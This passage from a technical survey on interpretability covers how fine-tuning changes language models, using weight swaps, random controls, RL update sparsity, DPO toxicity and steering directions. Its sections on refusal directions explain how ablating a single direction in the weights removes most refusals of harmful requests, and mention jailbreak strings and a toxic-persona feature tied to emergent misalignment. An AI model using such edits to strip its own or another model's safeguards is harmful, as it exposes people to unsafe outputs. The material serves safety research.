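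Interactions cause a different error. Suppose ten components are copies of one another, so that any one of them restores 0.5 of the gap and adding the others restores no more. An eleventh component independently restores 0.4. Ranking by individual contribution puts the ten copies first, so the curve stays flat at 0.5 until the eleventh component raises it to 0.9. This gives a $k_{90}$ of 11 and an effective number of about 11, although one copy and the independent component are enough. Measuring the remaining candidates again after each addition would find such a pair. The individual contributions add up to 5.4 times the gap, which is a warning sign.

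The effective number also depends on the direction of the swap. In the AND pair from earlier, the behaviour needs both components, so neither restores any of it alone. Denoising therefore gives an effective number of 0/0, which is undefined, while noising gives 2. The results are reversed for the OR pair, where either component is enough.

Effective rank avoids these problems because energy shares are never negative and always sum to 1. But it is computed from the weights alone, and the behaviour under study may depend mostly on a weak direction in $\Delta W$ and not at all on a strong one.

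### A test on medical specialists

*Beyond Endpoint Gains* (August 2026) applies swaps, random controls and reversion to two pairs of models in which a general assistant became a medical specialist. One pair is Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT and MedGemma-4B-IT. The other is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B. The paper measures accuracy on 1,810 multiple-choice questions from a medical licensing collection and two medical sections of the MMLU benchmark. Specialisation raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points (about 153 questions) in the Gemma pair and 4.5 points (about 82 questions) in the Qwen pair.

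The swaps are a coarse form of weight patching, applied to whole families of weight matrices. For a set $S$ of matrices in the decoder, the part of the model that processes text,

$$W_S(t)=W_0+t\,\Delta W_S$$

where $t=0$ gives the general model and $t=1$ inserts the specialist's weights for $S$ in full. The audit reports the fraction of the accuracy gain that each hybrid retains, which is $R(S)$.

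Inserting the whole decoder update retained 0.974 of the gain in the Gemma pair and 1.183 in the Qwen pair. The Qwen value is above 1 because the hybrid answered slightly more questions correctly than the specialist, and its 95% interval runs from 0.96 to 1.55. The hybrids need not match the specialists exactly, because they kept the general model's embeddings, normalisation weights and output matrices. These results show that the decoder weights account for the measured gain, so it makes sense to ask which of them matter.

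At full scale, the MLP update alone retained 0.699 of the gain in the Gemma pair and 1.024 in the Qwen pair, while attention alone retained 0.341 in the Qwen pair. Earlier research linked MLPs to stored knowledge, which might help explain their strong results. But they might also do well simply because they make up most of the update, since they hold 83% of the decoder parameters in Gemma and 87% in Qwen.

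To check this, the audit drew ten random sets of matrices for each comparison, matched to the named set by number of parameters, by energy of the weight change or by number of matrices. It also tested a mixed set containing all the attention matrices and the MLPs' down projections, which write each MLP's output to the residual stream. The table gives the retained gain at full scale.

| Named set | Its result | Random, equal parameters | Random, equal energy | Random, equal number of matrices |
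|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, MLPs | 0.699 | 0.814 | 0.563 | 0.437 |
| Gemma, attention and down projections | 0.510 | 0.417 | 0.416 | 0.703 |
| Qwen, MLPs | 1.024 | 1.115 | 1.098 | 0.680 |
| Qwen, attention and down projections | 0.841 | 0.667 | 0.660 | 1.117 |

### Why the skill is not simply in the MLPs

If the medical skill were in the MLPs, replacing some of the MLP matrices in the set with attention matrices should reduce the retained gain. The random sets with equal parameter counts roughly make that replacement, but in the Gemma pair they retained more of the gain, averaging 0.814 compared with 0.699 for the MLPs.

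Attention holds only 17% of Gemma's decoder parameters, so a random set as large as the MLPs must contain about 80% of the MLP parameters. The control therefore compares all of the MLPs with most of the MLPs plus some attention. It shows that the boundary between MLP and attention parameters doesn't mark where the skill is, but not that the model could do without the MLP changes.

Reverting parts of the specialist gives more direct evidence. When the audit returned all of MedGemma's MLPs to their original weights, 0.359 of the gain remained, so more than a third of it doesn't need changes to the MLPs. When it reverted the attention matrices instead, 0.699 remained, well below the 0.974 measured with the full update. If the skill were in the MLPs alone, we would expect the first value to be near 0 and the second near 0.974.

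The figure of 0.699 appears twice because the two experiments produce the same weights. Attention and MLPs together make up the whole decoder update, so reverting attention leaves exactly the MLP update. For the same reason, 0.359 is also the result for attention alone. The interaction between the two families is therefore

$$0.974-0.699-0.359=-0.084$$

which is small. The gain divides almost additively, and roughly in proportion to how much each family changed. The MLPs hold 65% of the energy of Gemma's update and retain 0.70 of the gain, while attention holds 35% and retains 0.36.

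These results do not prove that the MLPs are ordinary. In the Gemma pair, they beat the average random set of equal energy by more than one standard deviation. Comparing them with random sets that have the same number of matrices favours them even more, but this is unfair because MLP matrices are much larger than attention matrices. In the Qwen pair, all ten random sets of equal energy beat the MLPs. The mixed set is more interesting because it beat the average random set with equal parameters or equal energy in both pairs, and beat all twenty of those sets in the Qwen pair. This is modest evidence that some parts of the update matter more than their size suggests, although the researchers tested several sets and one might stand out by chance.

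The differences are also small, with the gap between 0.699 and 0.814 amounting to about 18 questions out of 1,810. At its best scale, 0.8, the Gemma MLP update retained 0.797 of the gain, with a 95% interval from 0.61 to 1.03. A claim of localisation requires the MLPs to do clearly better than random sets, and the data don't show this, though they also don't establish that random sets are better.

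For Qwen, attention and MLPs also cover the whole decoder update, so reverting attention should give the same result as inserting the MLPs alone. The reported values are 0.756 and 1.024, an unexplained difference of about 22 questions. Unless the two experiments differed in some other way, at least one value is wrong, so the Gemma results are the safer basis for conclusions about reversion.

The audit also included 7,325 non-medical questions to check for side effects. MedGemma's overall accuracy on them was 0.9 points higher than Gemma's, but its accuracy fell in some subjects. Reverting the MLPs recovered 0.593 of the loss in those subjects, and reverting attention recovered 0.279. Some of this recovery may be chance, because the researchers chose the subjects for having declined. Still, neither the MLPs nor attention contained the side effects separately from the medical gain.

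### Evidence for a small set of components

Other studies find that a small part of a network is enough to perform a task. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (September 2026), Li, Sen and colleagues fine-tuned four models of up to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They scored every edge (connection between components) by estimating how much worse the answer would be if the edge carried a signal from a corrupted prompt. When they kept only the 400 highest-scoring edges and set the rest to zero, the models retained about 90% of their performance on a sentiment task.

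To measure how these edges are distributed over the $L$ layers of a model, they added up the scores in each layer, divided by the total to get shares $p_\ell$, and computed the normalised entropy:

$$\tilde H=-\frac{1}{\log L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}p_\ell\log p_\ell$$

$\tilde H$ is 0 if a single layer has all the importance and 1 if every layer has an equal share. Its values ranged from 0.40 to 0.74. We can convert them into an effective number of layers, $L^{\tilde H}$, which for a 16-layer model would be between 3 and 8.

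The layers with the most important edges were often not the ones that fine-tuning changed most. Li and colleagues compared each head's attention pattern before and after training, and these changes were spread more evenly over the layers than causal importance was. The internal representations, measured separately, changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. The size of a change is therefore a poor guide to its importance. The medical audit found something similar for neurons, whose importance it roughly estimated from activation strength and outgoing weights. It listed the 100 most important neurons for medical questions and the 100 whose activations had changed most. Only 21% of the neurons on either list were on both.

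The evidence for concentration is weaker than the entropy values suggest. The layer shares include only the top 400 edges, so the calculation leaves out the long tail. Corrupting 400 random edges as a control also did considerable damage, lowering performance by 44% to 67%, compared with 79% to 86% for the top 400.

These scores also measure something different from a cross-model swap. They come from clean and corrupted prompts within the fine-tuned model, so they identify edges that it uses for the task. Some of those edges may have worked the same way before fine-tuning. A task can depend on a small circuit even if the improvement on it comes from many small changes elsewhere.

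The earlier paper *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues, 2023) compares the two models more directly by grafting, which copies selected fine-tuned weights into the pretrained model. Li and colleagues summarise the result as showing that a small subset of the parameters can be sufficient for a task-specific skill. Grafting is a denoising test on individual weights, so other subsets might work equally well.

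### Sparse updates from reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model by rewarding some of its outputs over others, and it seems to be the clearest case of a small change with a large effect. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public checkpoints from before and after RL, counting a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than $10^{-5}$. RL left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% for ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

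They then repeated two training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new models scored slightly higher on average than the original ones, and at least 90% of their weights matched the originals within the tolerance. This shows that the remaining weights did not need to be trained, although the researchers had to complete a full run to find out which ones to train. To show that the selected weights are special, they would also have to train random sets of the same size.

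The sparsity may come from the training data rather than from RL itself. When Mukherjee and colleagues used supervised training on a model's own filtered answers, 91% of the weights stayed unchanged. Preference training on text unlike the model's own output left only about 7% unchanged. They suggest that training on data close to what the model already produces requires less change.

Later studies attribute much of the sparsity to rounding. Most released models store their weights in bf16, a format with 8 significant bits, so a weight $w$ has to move by roughly $|w|/256$ before its stored value changes. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of the weights received a nonzero gradient at each RL step, yet about 99% of the stored values stayed the same. At the learning rate used in the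 paper, a typical step moves a weight by about 0.000003. A weight of 0.02 would have to move by about 0.00008, which takes about 26 steps in the same direction.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, tested whether the stored values were identical instead of using a fixed tolerance, because the spacing between bf16 numbers depends on their size. By this test, RL left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, still far more than supervised training usually did. Most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. Both papers cite a 2025 finding that the sparsity also disappears when training keeps the weights in 32-bit precision.

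The sparsity still matters when comparing two released models, even if it results from rounding. If a weight has the same stored value in both, swapping it changes nothing, whatever happened during training. The difference can therefore lie only in the weights whose stored values differ. But the small number of these weights is not evidence that the training signal was concentrated on a few weights.

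RL runs from the same base model change the same weights more often than chance would predict. Zhu and colleagues compared five such runs that used different data and algorithms. In one middle layer, the overlap between the changed positions of two runs averaged 55% to 60% across the weight matrices, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. Runs on mathematics and on code changed many of the same positions, so the shared pattern probably reflects the base model more than the skill being trained.

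Mukherjee and colleagues found similar sparsity in nearly every layer and weight matrix, apart from the normalisation weights, which hardly changed, so the changed weights do not single out one part of the network. The changes also had 99.2% to 99.8% of the maximum rank. This high rank is weak evidence of spread, since Altaf's random matrices reached 99.6% by a similar count. In two later training stages of OLMo 2 1B, Altaf found that only 13% and 3% of the update's directions were stronger than the strongest direction that rounding alone could produce, so much of the apparent rank may be rounding error.

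### How the verdict depends on unit, budget and metric

Whether a difference looks sparse or widespread can depend entirely on the unit we count. An RL update that changes 20% of the weights is sparse if we count weights, but it may change weights in every attention head in the model. Similarly, the 400 edges that Li and colleagues selected in GPT-2 small involve between 80 and 109 of the 144 attention heads, depending on the task. The task looks localised in a diagram of connections, but a researcher who wanted to swap or ablate whole heads would have to include more than half of them.

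The budget is the amount of change that a set may contain, which can be measured by energy as well as by number of parameters. Multiplying an update by $t$ multiplies its energy by $t^2$. At $t=0.5$, Gemma's whole decoder update has 25% of its original energy and retained 0.863 of the medical gain. At $t=0.4$, it has 16% of the energy and retained 0.758. The MLP update alone, at full scale, has 65% of the energy but retained only 0.699. Scaling down the whole update therefore preserved more of the gain with much less energy than keeping only the MLP changes at full strength.

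Altaf found a similar result for directions inside the weight matrices of Qwen3-0.6B. Scaling the whole post-training update by about 0.75 raised accuracy on mathematics problems by 3.4 points. Shrinking only the weaker directions to give an update of the same size changed accuracy by 0.6 points, with an interval that included zero. Both edits seemed to lower accuracy on a second benchmark of difficult science questions, so uniform scaling is not generally the better edit. It is still a useful control, because if a set retains less of the gain than a uniformly weakened update of equal energy, there is little reason to call the difference localised.

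The measured spread depends on both the behavioural score and the cutoff. In the example with 51 components, restoring 50% of the gap takes one component, but restoring 90% takes 41. Counts of directions above a strength threshold can also change with the threshold. When Altaf counted directions with at least 10% of the strongest direction's strength instead of 1%, the count for the Qwen2.5-0.5B update went from 2% below noise to 18% below. Accuracy also distorts the recovery curve because it is thresholded, so many small contributions can leave the curve flat and make the last few components look decisive.

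### What to report

- The unit of analysis, how many such units the model has, and the result for at least one coarser unit.
- The full recovery curve from joint swaps, on prompts that were not used for the ranking, with the numbers needed for 50% and 90%.
- The effective number of components, with the swap direction, the sum of the positive contributions and the sum of the negative ones. If the total is far from the gap, the interactions are too large for the effective number to mean much.
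- Results for at least ten random sets matched by parameters and ten matched by energy, with their range and how much of the named set they contain.
- The result for the whole update scaled down to the same energy as the named set.
- The fraction of the behaviour that remains when the named set is reverted in the fine-tuned model.
- For any rank of a weight change, the same measure on a random matrix of the same shape and on an update from training unrelated to the behaviour.
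- For any count of changed weights, the number format, the tolerance and the learning rate.
- Uncertainty intervals, and the size of the main differences in test questions or prompts.

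## Finding a direction that many components write together

A difference that takes hundreds of components to restore can still have a compact description. Every attention head and MLP adds its output to the same residual stream, so many small contributions can add up along one direction. That direction is then a more useful unit of analysis than any single component that writes along it.

### Two hundred small contributions

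Suppose that after fine-tuning, 200 components each write 0.05 along a unit direction $\hat r$, and that the model refuses a request whenever the total along $\hat r$ exceeds 5. The total is $200\times0.05=10$. Removing any 99 components leaves $101\times0.05=5.05$, so the model still refuses. Removing one more brings the total to exactly 5, and the refusals stop. If the base model's total is 0, it starts refusing only once 101 tuned components have been inserted. Swapping a single component between the models therefore doesn't change whether either one refuses. The effective number of components, computed from what each one writes, is 200.

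Projecting out the direction deletes the part of the residual stream that lies along $\hat r$, which sets the total to 0 and stops the refusals at once. It also changes each component's output much less than ablation does. If a component's output has length 1, the projection removes only 0.25% of its squared length.

The direction is also much easier to detect in the sum than in any single output. If the remaining parts of the 200 outputs point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and their sum has length about $\sqrt{200\times0.9975}\approx14.1$. The parts along $\hat r$ don't cancel, and their sum has length 10. The cosine similarity with $\hat r$ is therefore 0.05 for each output but $10/\sqrt{10^2+14.1^2}\approx0.58$ for the sum.

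### From an average difference to a tested direction

To find such a direction, a researcher collects residual states under two conditions and subtracts the averages. The conditions can be two sets of prompts, $A$ and $B$, in the tuned model, or the same prompts in both models:

$$r_{\text{prompts}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\in A}\,h(x;M_1)-\mathbb{E}_{x\in B}\,h(x;M_1),\qquad r_{\text{models}}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(x;M_1)-h(x;M_0)\big]$$

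The contrast between prompts includes distinctions that the base model already made. The contrast between models includes every average shift from training, such as a change of tone. Researchers also use these shifts as clues when they audit a model. In a same-lineage pair, subtracting the base model's $r_{\text{prompts}}$ from the other model's leaves only the part of the distinction that changed.

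Researchers then add the direction where the behaviour is normally absent, replacing $h$ with $h+\alpha\hat r$ for some strength $\alpha$. If the behaviour appears, the direction is sufficient to produce it. Projecting the direction out, $h\leftarrow h-\hat r\hat r^\top h$, tests whether it is necessary for the behaviour. Later components can write along the direction again, so researchers often project it out at every layer. Random directions should have little effect in either test.

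Zero can be the wrong replacement value here, as it can for a neuron, so a cross-model patch along the direction uses the base model's own value on the same input:

$$h_1\leftarrow h_1+\hat r\hat r^\top(h_0-h_1)$$

The last step is to attribute the direction to the components that write it. Let $a_c^0$ and $a_c^1$ be the average outputs of component $c$ in the two models. If $r$ is the average difference between the models at some layer, the contributions of the embedding and of all components up to that layer add up exactly to its length:

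$$\sum_c \hat r\cdot(a_c^1-a_c^0)=\lVert r\rVert$$

These are direct contributions, so finding the trained change still takes weight swaps.

### The refusal direction

In the best-known example, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between the average activations for 128 harmful instructions and for 128 harmless ones. They computed it at every layer and at each chat template token after the instruction, which gave many candidate directions. Using separate validation prompts, they chose the candidate that best suppressed refusal when removed and best induced it when added, with little other change in behaviour.

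Projecting this direction out at every layer and token greatly reduced refusals on 100 new harmful instructions. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

Replacing every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with $W-\hat r\hat r^\top W$ builds the same projection into the weights. This edit removes only one direction, but it changes the embeddings and the output matrices of every attention and MLP layer. On 159 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, the edited Qwen 7B complied with 79%, compared with 7% before the edit. The edited Llama-2 7B complied with 80% without its default system prompt but only 23% with it, so removing one direction doesn't always remove most refusals. Scores for general knowledge and mathematics barely changed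 in most models, but scores on TruthfulQA, which includes questions about conspiracies and misinformation, fell consistently.

Arditi and colleagues also looked for the components that write the direction in the smallest Qwen model. They projected each attention head's output onto that direction and examined the eight heads that contributed most, which normally attend to the instruction. When the researchers appended a string known to defeat refusals, these heads attended to the string instead and wrote much less along the direction. They ran this analysis on one model and one string.

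The experiments compare prompts within a chat model, so they don't show that chat training created the direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 findings that base models already refuse a substantial share of requests and that refusal directions from chat models also work in base models. Chat training may mostly have strengthened something already there. Arditi and colleagues call their result an existence proof and acknowledge that the direction might represent harm or danger instead of refusal.

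### Several refusal directions with a common part

Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each of 11 groups of prompts, including hate speech, questions with missing information, requests that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that sound dangerous. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were almost perpendicular.

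Joad and colleagues tested the directions on 200 prompts, half harmful and half benign, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each kind. Adding any of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of each kind. Results for Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B were mostly similar, although the direction for incomplete questions had no effect in Qwen. They conclude that the directions act as one shared control over whether the model refuses, and differ mainly in their effect on how it words the refusal. But at these strengths the models refuse almost everything, which would hide many differences between the directions.

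Projecting the directions out shows more of these differences. The table gives the share of previously refused harmful prompts that the model stopped refusing, pooled over all the groups.

| Direction projected out | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group's direction (range over the 11) | 0–14% | 14–39% | 1–74% |
| Direction from a mixture of all groups | 81% | 70% | 87% |

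Geometry can explain why adding makes the directions look alike and projecting out doesn't. Suppose every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding one direction moves the state half as far along any other, and doubling the strength makes up for the difference. A projection has no strength to increase, so it removes only $0.5^2=25\%$ of a signal along another direction. The average of all 11 directions has a cosine of $\sqrt{(1+10\times0.5)/11}\approx0.74$ with each of them, so projecting out the average removes about 55% of each signal. If refusal depends on a threshold, removing this much could be enough to stop it.

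Joad and colleagues also report that removing a safety direction almost eliminates refusals of harmful requests. This is hard to reconcile with the pooled test, in which their general safety direction changed only 2% to 14% of refusals.

They then used sparse autoencoders to break the directions down into features. A small core of features appeared across the groups, while a long tail was specific to one topic or style of refusal. Reconstructions from the highest-ranked features had average cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97 with the original directions. The 11 directions are apparently different mixtures of partly shared features. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes 2025 work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found cones of directions in which any direction can control refusal. One direction may therefore be enough to control refusal in a test even though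 the model has many such directions.

### Toxicity reduction across all MLP neurons

Preference training to reduce toxic language is a clearer example of a change spread across components. One explanation from 2024 was that direct preference optimisation (DPO) works mainly by weakening a few neurons that write toxic content. Yang, Sondej and colleagues tested this in four models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024). They trained a linear classifier to separate toxic from non-toxic comments using the final layer's residual state, and took the classifier's weights as the toxicity direction. They then selected the 256 neurons whose outgoing weights most closely matched this direction and, in the original model, set each neuron's activation to its average after DPO.

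To measure the effect, they had each model continue 1,199 prompts designed to elicit toxic text and scored the continuations with a separate toxicity classifier. The table converts their scores into shares of DPO's reduction in toxicity.

| Intervention on the original model | GPT-2 Medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch the 256 most toxic neurons | 24% | 3% | 2% | 16% |
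| Subtract the toxicity direction at the final layer | 70% | 63% | 94% | 50% |
| Patch all neurons that write less toxicity after DPO | 121% | 85% | 94% | 117% |

DPO barely changed the neurons' outgoing weights, which kept a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals. But small changes throughout the network shifted the activations of all the MLP neurons. Between 52% and 58% of the neurons wrote less along the toxicity direction after training, and the others wrote more. The drop in toxicity is the difference between the total decrease and the total increase, both of which are large.

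Yang and colleagues sort the neurons that write less toxicity after training into four groups, according to whether their outgoing weights point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before training. The last row of the table shows the result of patching all four groups. Together they contain more than half of all MLP neurons, which is far too many to count as a location. Patching them can lower toxicity more than DPO itself does, possibly because the groups leave out the neurons that write more toxicity after training.

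The direction describes the change much more briefly, but the second row doesn't measure how much of DPO's effect lies along it, because Yang and colleagues chose the strength of the subtraction. A stronger subtraction lowers toxicity further but makes the text less fluent. Patching in the DPO model's own values along the direction would measure that share more directly.

They also built an edit that doesn't require a tuned model. It shifts each neuron's activation according to how its outgoing weights align with the toxicity direction. At suitable settings, it lowered toxicity as much as DPO did in Llama and more than DPO did in the other three models. The edited models reproduced ordinary text somewhat less well than the DPO models, with a word-overlap score in Llama of 0.196 compared with 0.221 after DPO.

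### A direction for a toxic persona

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The model that Loos and Eberle trained on bad medical advice is one example. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to look for features that can produce this behaviour. Feature 10, known as the "toxic persona" feature, steered the original model towards misalignment most effectively.

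The name is based partly on the training documents that activate the feature most strongly, which contain quotes from morally questionable characters. Among jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards), those that try to change which character the assistant is playing activate it most strongly. The paper concludes that the feature represents a character with consistent traits rather than a single trait. This could help explain why the effects of narrow training spread, since a model that adopts such a character for medical questions might keep it for other questions.

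The steering result shows that the original model could already produce the behaviour when steered along this direction. To show that a fine-tuned model's misalignment depends on the direction, researchers would have to project it out of that model. They could test whether several fine-tuned models share one direction by extracting it from one model and removing it from another trained on different data. If that reduces misalignment about as much as removing the second model's own direction does, the two models probably share a mechanism.

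### Sixteen directions that the expected explanation missed

A direction that looks like the obvious explanation for a skill can transfer almost none of it. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* shows this for questions like "What month is four months after June?" Llama-3.1-8B answered 36.3% of 1,074 such questions correctly, and most of its errors were on questions with large numbers of months.

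Earlier work had found that the model places numbers on circles in its activation space, with one circle for each of several periods. On the circle with period 10, for example, 3 and 13 share a point. Fine-tuning the model on the correct answers raised its accuracy to 71.9%. Accuracy reached 73.3% when the model was instead trained only to arrange its internal representations of the starting month and the number of months more neatly on the circles. Both methods made the circles sharper, so the circles seemed a likely source of the improvement.

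To test this, the researchers copied the tuned model's activations into the base model at layer 18, but only within the 14 dimensions that contained the supervised circles. Accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%. They then chose other directions by applying a singular value decomposition to a matrix of the differences between the two models' activations, with one row per question. This method ranks directions by how much the models differ along them. Patching the leading directions had a large effect.

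| Patched into the base model | Model trained on answers | Model trained on circles |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.3% | 36.3% |
| The leading direction | 54.1% | 49.2% |
| The 16 leading directions | 65.5% | 68.9% |
| The 64 leading directions | 71.3% | 73.0% |
| Fine-tuned model, for comparison | 71.9% | 73.3% |

Patching 16 random directions left accuracy at 36.5%. The reported recovery of 91% to 94% is the accuracy with 16 directions divided by the tuned model's accuracy. The unpatched base model scores about 50% by that measure. The 16 directions recover $(65.5-36.3)/(71.9-36.3)=82\%$ of the accuracy gained from tuning for the model trained on answers and 88% for the model trained on circles.

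The 16 directions mainly carry the sum of the starting month's number and the number of months added. The researchers averaged the tuned model's activations in the subspace spanned by these directions over all questions with the same sum, and patched in the average. Accuracy reached 62.9% for one tuned model and 60.5% for the other. Averaging by the number of months added instead gave only 38.5% and 22.2%, even though that number accounted for more of the variation in the differences than the sum did.

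The circles may have failed because earlier work located the computation of the sum at layer 18, so a correction to the two inputs there may come too late. The circles still mattered during training, since accuracy fell to 28.4% when the researchers trained the model to form the same patterns in a random subspace. The result was similar on a second task, breaking lines of text at a fixed width, where patching the supervised three-dimensional representation of line length reduced the average error only from 13.5 characters to 12.9. Fine-tuning had reduced it to 4.6 or 7.3.

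In the months experiment, fine-tuning altered only the MLP in layer 3 in one version and in layer 4 in the other. The 16 directions at layer 18 describe the effect of that change after more than a dozen unchanged layers have processed it. In the version trained on circles, the update to each weight matrix had rank 1, yet 16 directions at layer 18 did not recover the whole gain. A low-rank change to the weights can therefore produce a difference in the activations that takes more directions to describe.

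### Rebuilding a reasoning model's advantage

An average difference assumes that training shifted the model in much the same way on every token. A model trained to reason at length may instead differ from its base model mainly in when it checks a result or abandons an approach. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* examines this with constructive model diffing, which tries to rebuild the reasoning model's advantage by steering the base model. The method has three steps:

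1. Train a small sparse autoencoder on the reasoning model's activations, averaged over each sentence. Its 5 to 15 features serve as categories of reasoning, such as checking an intermediate result or setting a subgoal.
2. Run the reasoning model's solutions through the base model and find the tokens where the two models prefer different continuations. Train one vector per category so that adding it to the base model's activations makes the reasoning model's choice more likely. A small network learns how strongly to add it.
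3. Let the base model write a solution while the reasoning model processes the same text. Whenever their next tokens differ, use the reasoning model's activations to choose a category and add that category's vector to the base model.

The researchers applied this to nine pairs of models and three sets of mathematics problems. For four models trained by RL, the steered base model recovered an average of 76% of the gain in accuracy. For four models trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions, the average in the paper's results table is about 8%. The paper gives this average as 11%, which seems to include a ninth model trained both ways.

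The comparison at 32 billion parameters is the most convincing because both reasoning models came from the same base model and performed about equally well. On grade-school problems, steering raised the base model's accuracy from 69.5% to 95.5% for the RL pair, compared with 97.2% for the reasoning model. For the imitation pair, it raised accuracy from 69.4% to 78.4%, compared with 97.6% for the reasoning model. The paper concludes that RL mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while imitation also teaches new ones.

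Control experiments on two RL pairs support the choice of vectors and categories. The full method recovered about 77% of the gain in both pairs. Choosing categories at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the base model perform worse than no steering. Steering at random positions recovered 28% of the gain in the larger pair and none of it in the smaller.

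The paper also argues that steering can't be supplying the answers because it affects only about 5% to 12% of tokens in the RL pairs. This argument is weak because even that few tokens could convey an answer. Each choice among 15 categories can convey up to $\log_2 15\approx3.9$ bits, so steering 8% of the tokens in a 500-token solution, or 40 tokens, could convey about 156 bits. A three-digit answer needs only about 10. The reasoning model also determines where the steering happens. The method may not transmit answers, but a version that chose categories from the base model's own activations would be better evidence that training mainly taught timing.

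Low recovery is also ambiguous. The researchers acknowledge that imitation may have taught new abilities, or that their procedure may have failed to find vectors for abilities the base model already had.

### When a patch activates an unused pathway

Patching along a direction can change behaviour through a route that neither model was using. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, $(u,w)$. Later components read only $w$, which is 0 in both models. The tuned model's state is $(2,0)$ and the base model's is $(0,0)$, so copying the whole state into the base model does not change its output.

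Now patch only along $\hat v=(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The tuned state's projection onto $\hat v$ is $\sqrt2$ and the base state's is 0, so the patch adds

$$\sqrt2\,\hat v=(1,1)$$

to the base state. This raises $w$ to 1 and changes the output. A researcher might conclude that $\hat v$ carries the difference between the models, although the patch worked only by giving $w$ a value that it has in neither model.

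Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned of this problem in 2023, and a 2024 reply by Wu, Geiger and colleagues challenged their description of it as an illusion. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* cites both in its discussion of misleading patches. One difficulty with the warning is that a pathway unused on the tested prompts, such as a backup head, can still be part of how the model works. An effect through an inactive pathway shows what the model can do but doesn't explain the difference observed in normal use.

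Swapping the full state at the same place is a useful check. If a patch along one direction has a much larger effect than the full swap, the direction is suspect. Directions that researchers optimise to change the behaviour are especially prone to this problem, because the optimisation favours any direction that changes the behaviour, regardless of how it does so. In the example, it would favour $\hat v$ over $u$, even though the two states actually differ along $u$. Patching along $u$ has no effect, which is the correct result.

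If a vector works through a pathway that the base model never normally uses, it doesn't show that the base model could already reason that way. The vectors in constructive diffing are more vulnerable to this problem because the researchers trained them to reproduce the reasoning model's choices. One could check whether the base model's own activations move along the vector when the model corrects a mistake without steering. The 16 directions in the months experiment are less vulnerable, since they come from measured differences between the models and adding more of them brings accuracy closer to the tuned model's.

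### Separating causes within one direction

An average difference also combines everything that distinguishes the two conditions. If a model refuses the harmful requests and answers the harmless ones, the difference mixes harmfulness with refusal. *Minionese* describes 2025 experiments in which Zhao and colleagues separated the two, finding a harmfulness direction at the instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

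The two parts can be estimated if the model sometimes answers harmful requests and sometimes refuses harmless ones. Let $m_{HR}$ and $m_{HA}$ be the average activations for harmful requests that the model refused and answered, and $m_{BR}$ and $m_{BA}$ the same averages for benign requests. Then

$$r_{\text{harm}}=\tfrac12\big[(m_{HR}-m_{BR})+(m_{HA}-m_{BA})\big],\qquad r_{\text{refusal}}=\tfrac12\big[(m_{HR}-m_{HA})+(m_{BR}-m_{BA})\big]$$

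The two sum to exactly $m_{HR}-m_{BA}$, the contrast that Joad and colleagues used to compute the directions they added to their models. Any direction computed this way contains both parts, whatever it is called.

The split is only approximate, because harmful requests that a model answers tend to be milder or more cleverly worded than those it refuses. Even so, projecting out $r_{\text{refusal}}$ should stop the refusals but leave the model able to classify the requests as harmful. Projecting out $r_{\text{harm}}$ should impair the classification, which might in turn reduce refusals. If both projections have the same effects, the data don't support treating harm and refusal as separate directions in that model.

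## Using a location to choose where to edit

Researchers often look for a location because they want to change something there, such as removing a fact, weakening a habit or undoing an unwanted effect of fine-tuning. This assumes that the best place to change a behaviour is the place where they located it. Sun and colleagues relied on that assumption when they merged specialist models according to weight-patching scores. We can test it by making the same kind of edit at the located site and at other sites, then comparing the results. Most such tests concern facts in a single model, because a fact is easy to rewrite and the result is easy to check.

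### Tracing a fact and rewriting it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues ran the best-known test in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023). They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model with 28 layers, completes correctly, such as the country where the Autonomous University of Madrid is. For each fact, they measured where the model carries the information and how well an edit works at different layers.

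They located the facts with causal tracing, a form of denoising between two inputs. The researcher adds random noise to the subject's token embeddings, which usually destroys the answer, then restores some of the clean activations and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. With $s$ for the subject, $\tilde s$ for its noised version, $r$ for the relation, $o$ for the right answer and $v_{t,\ell}$ for the clean MLP activations at token $t$ around layer $\ell$, the tracing effect is

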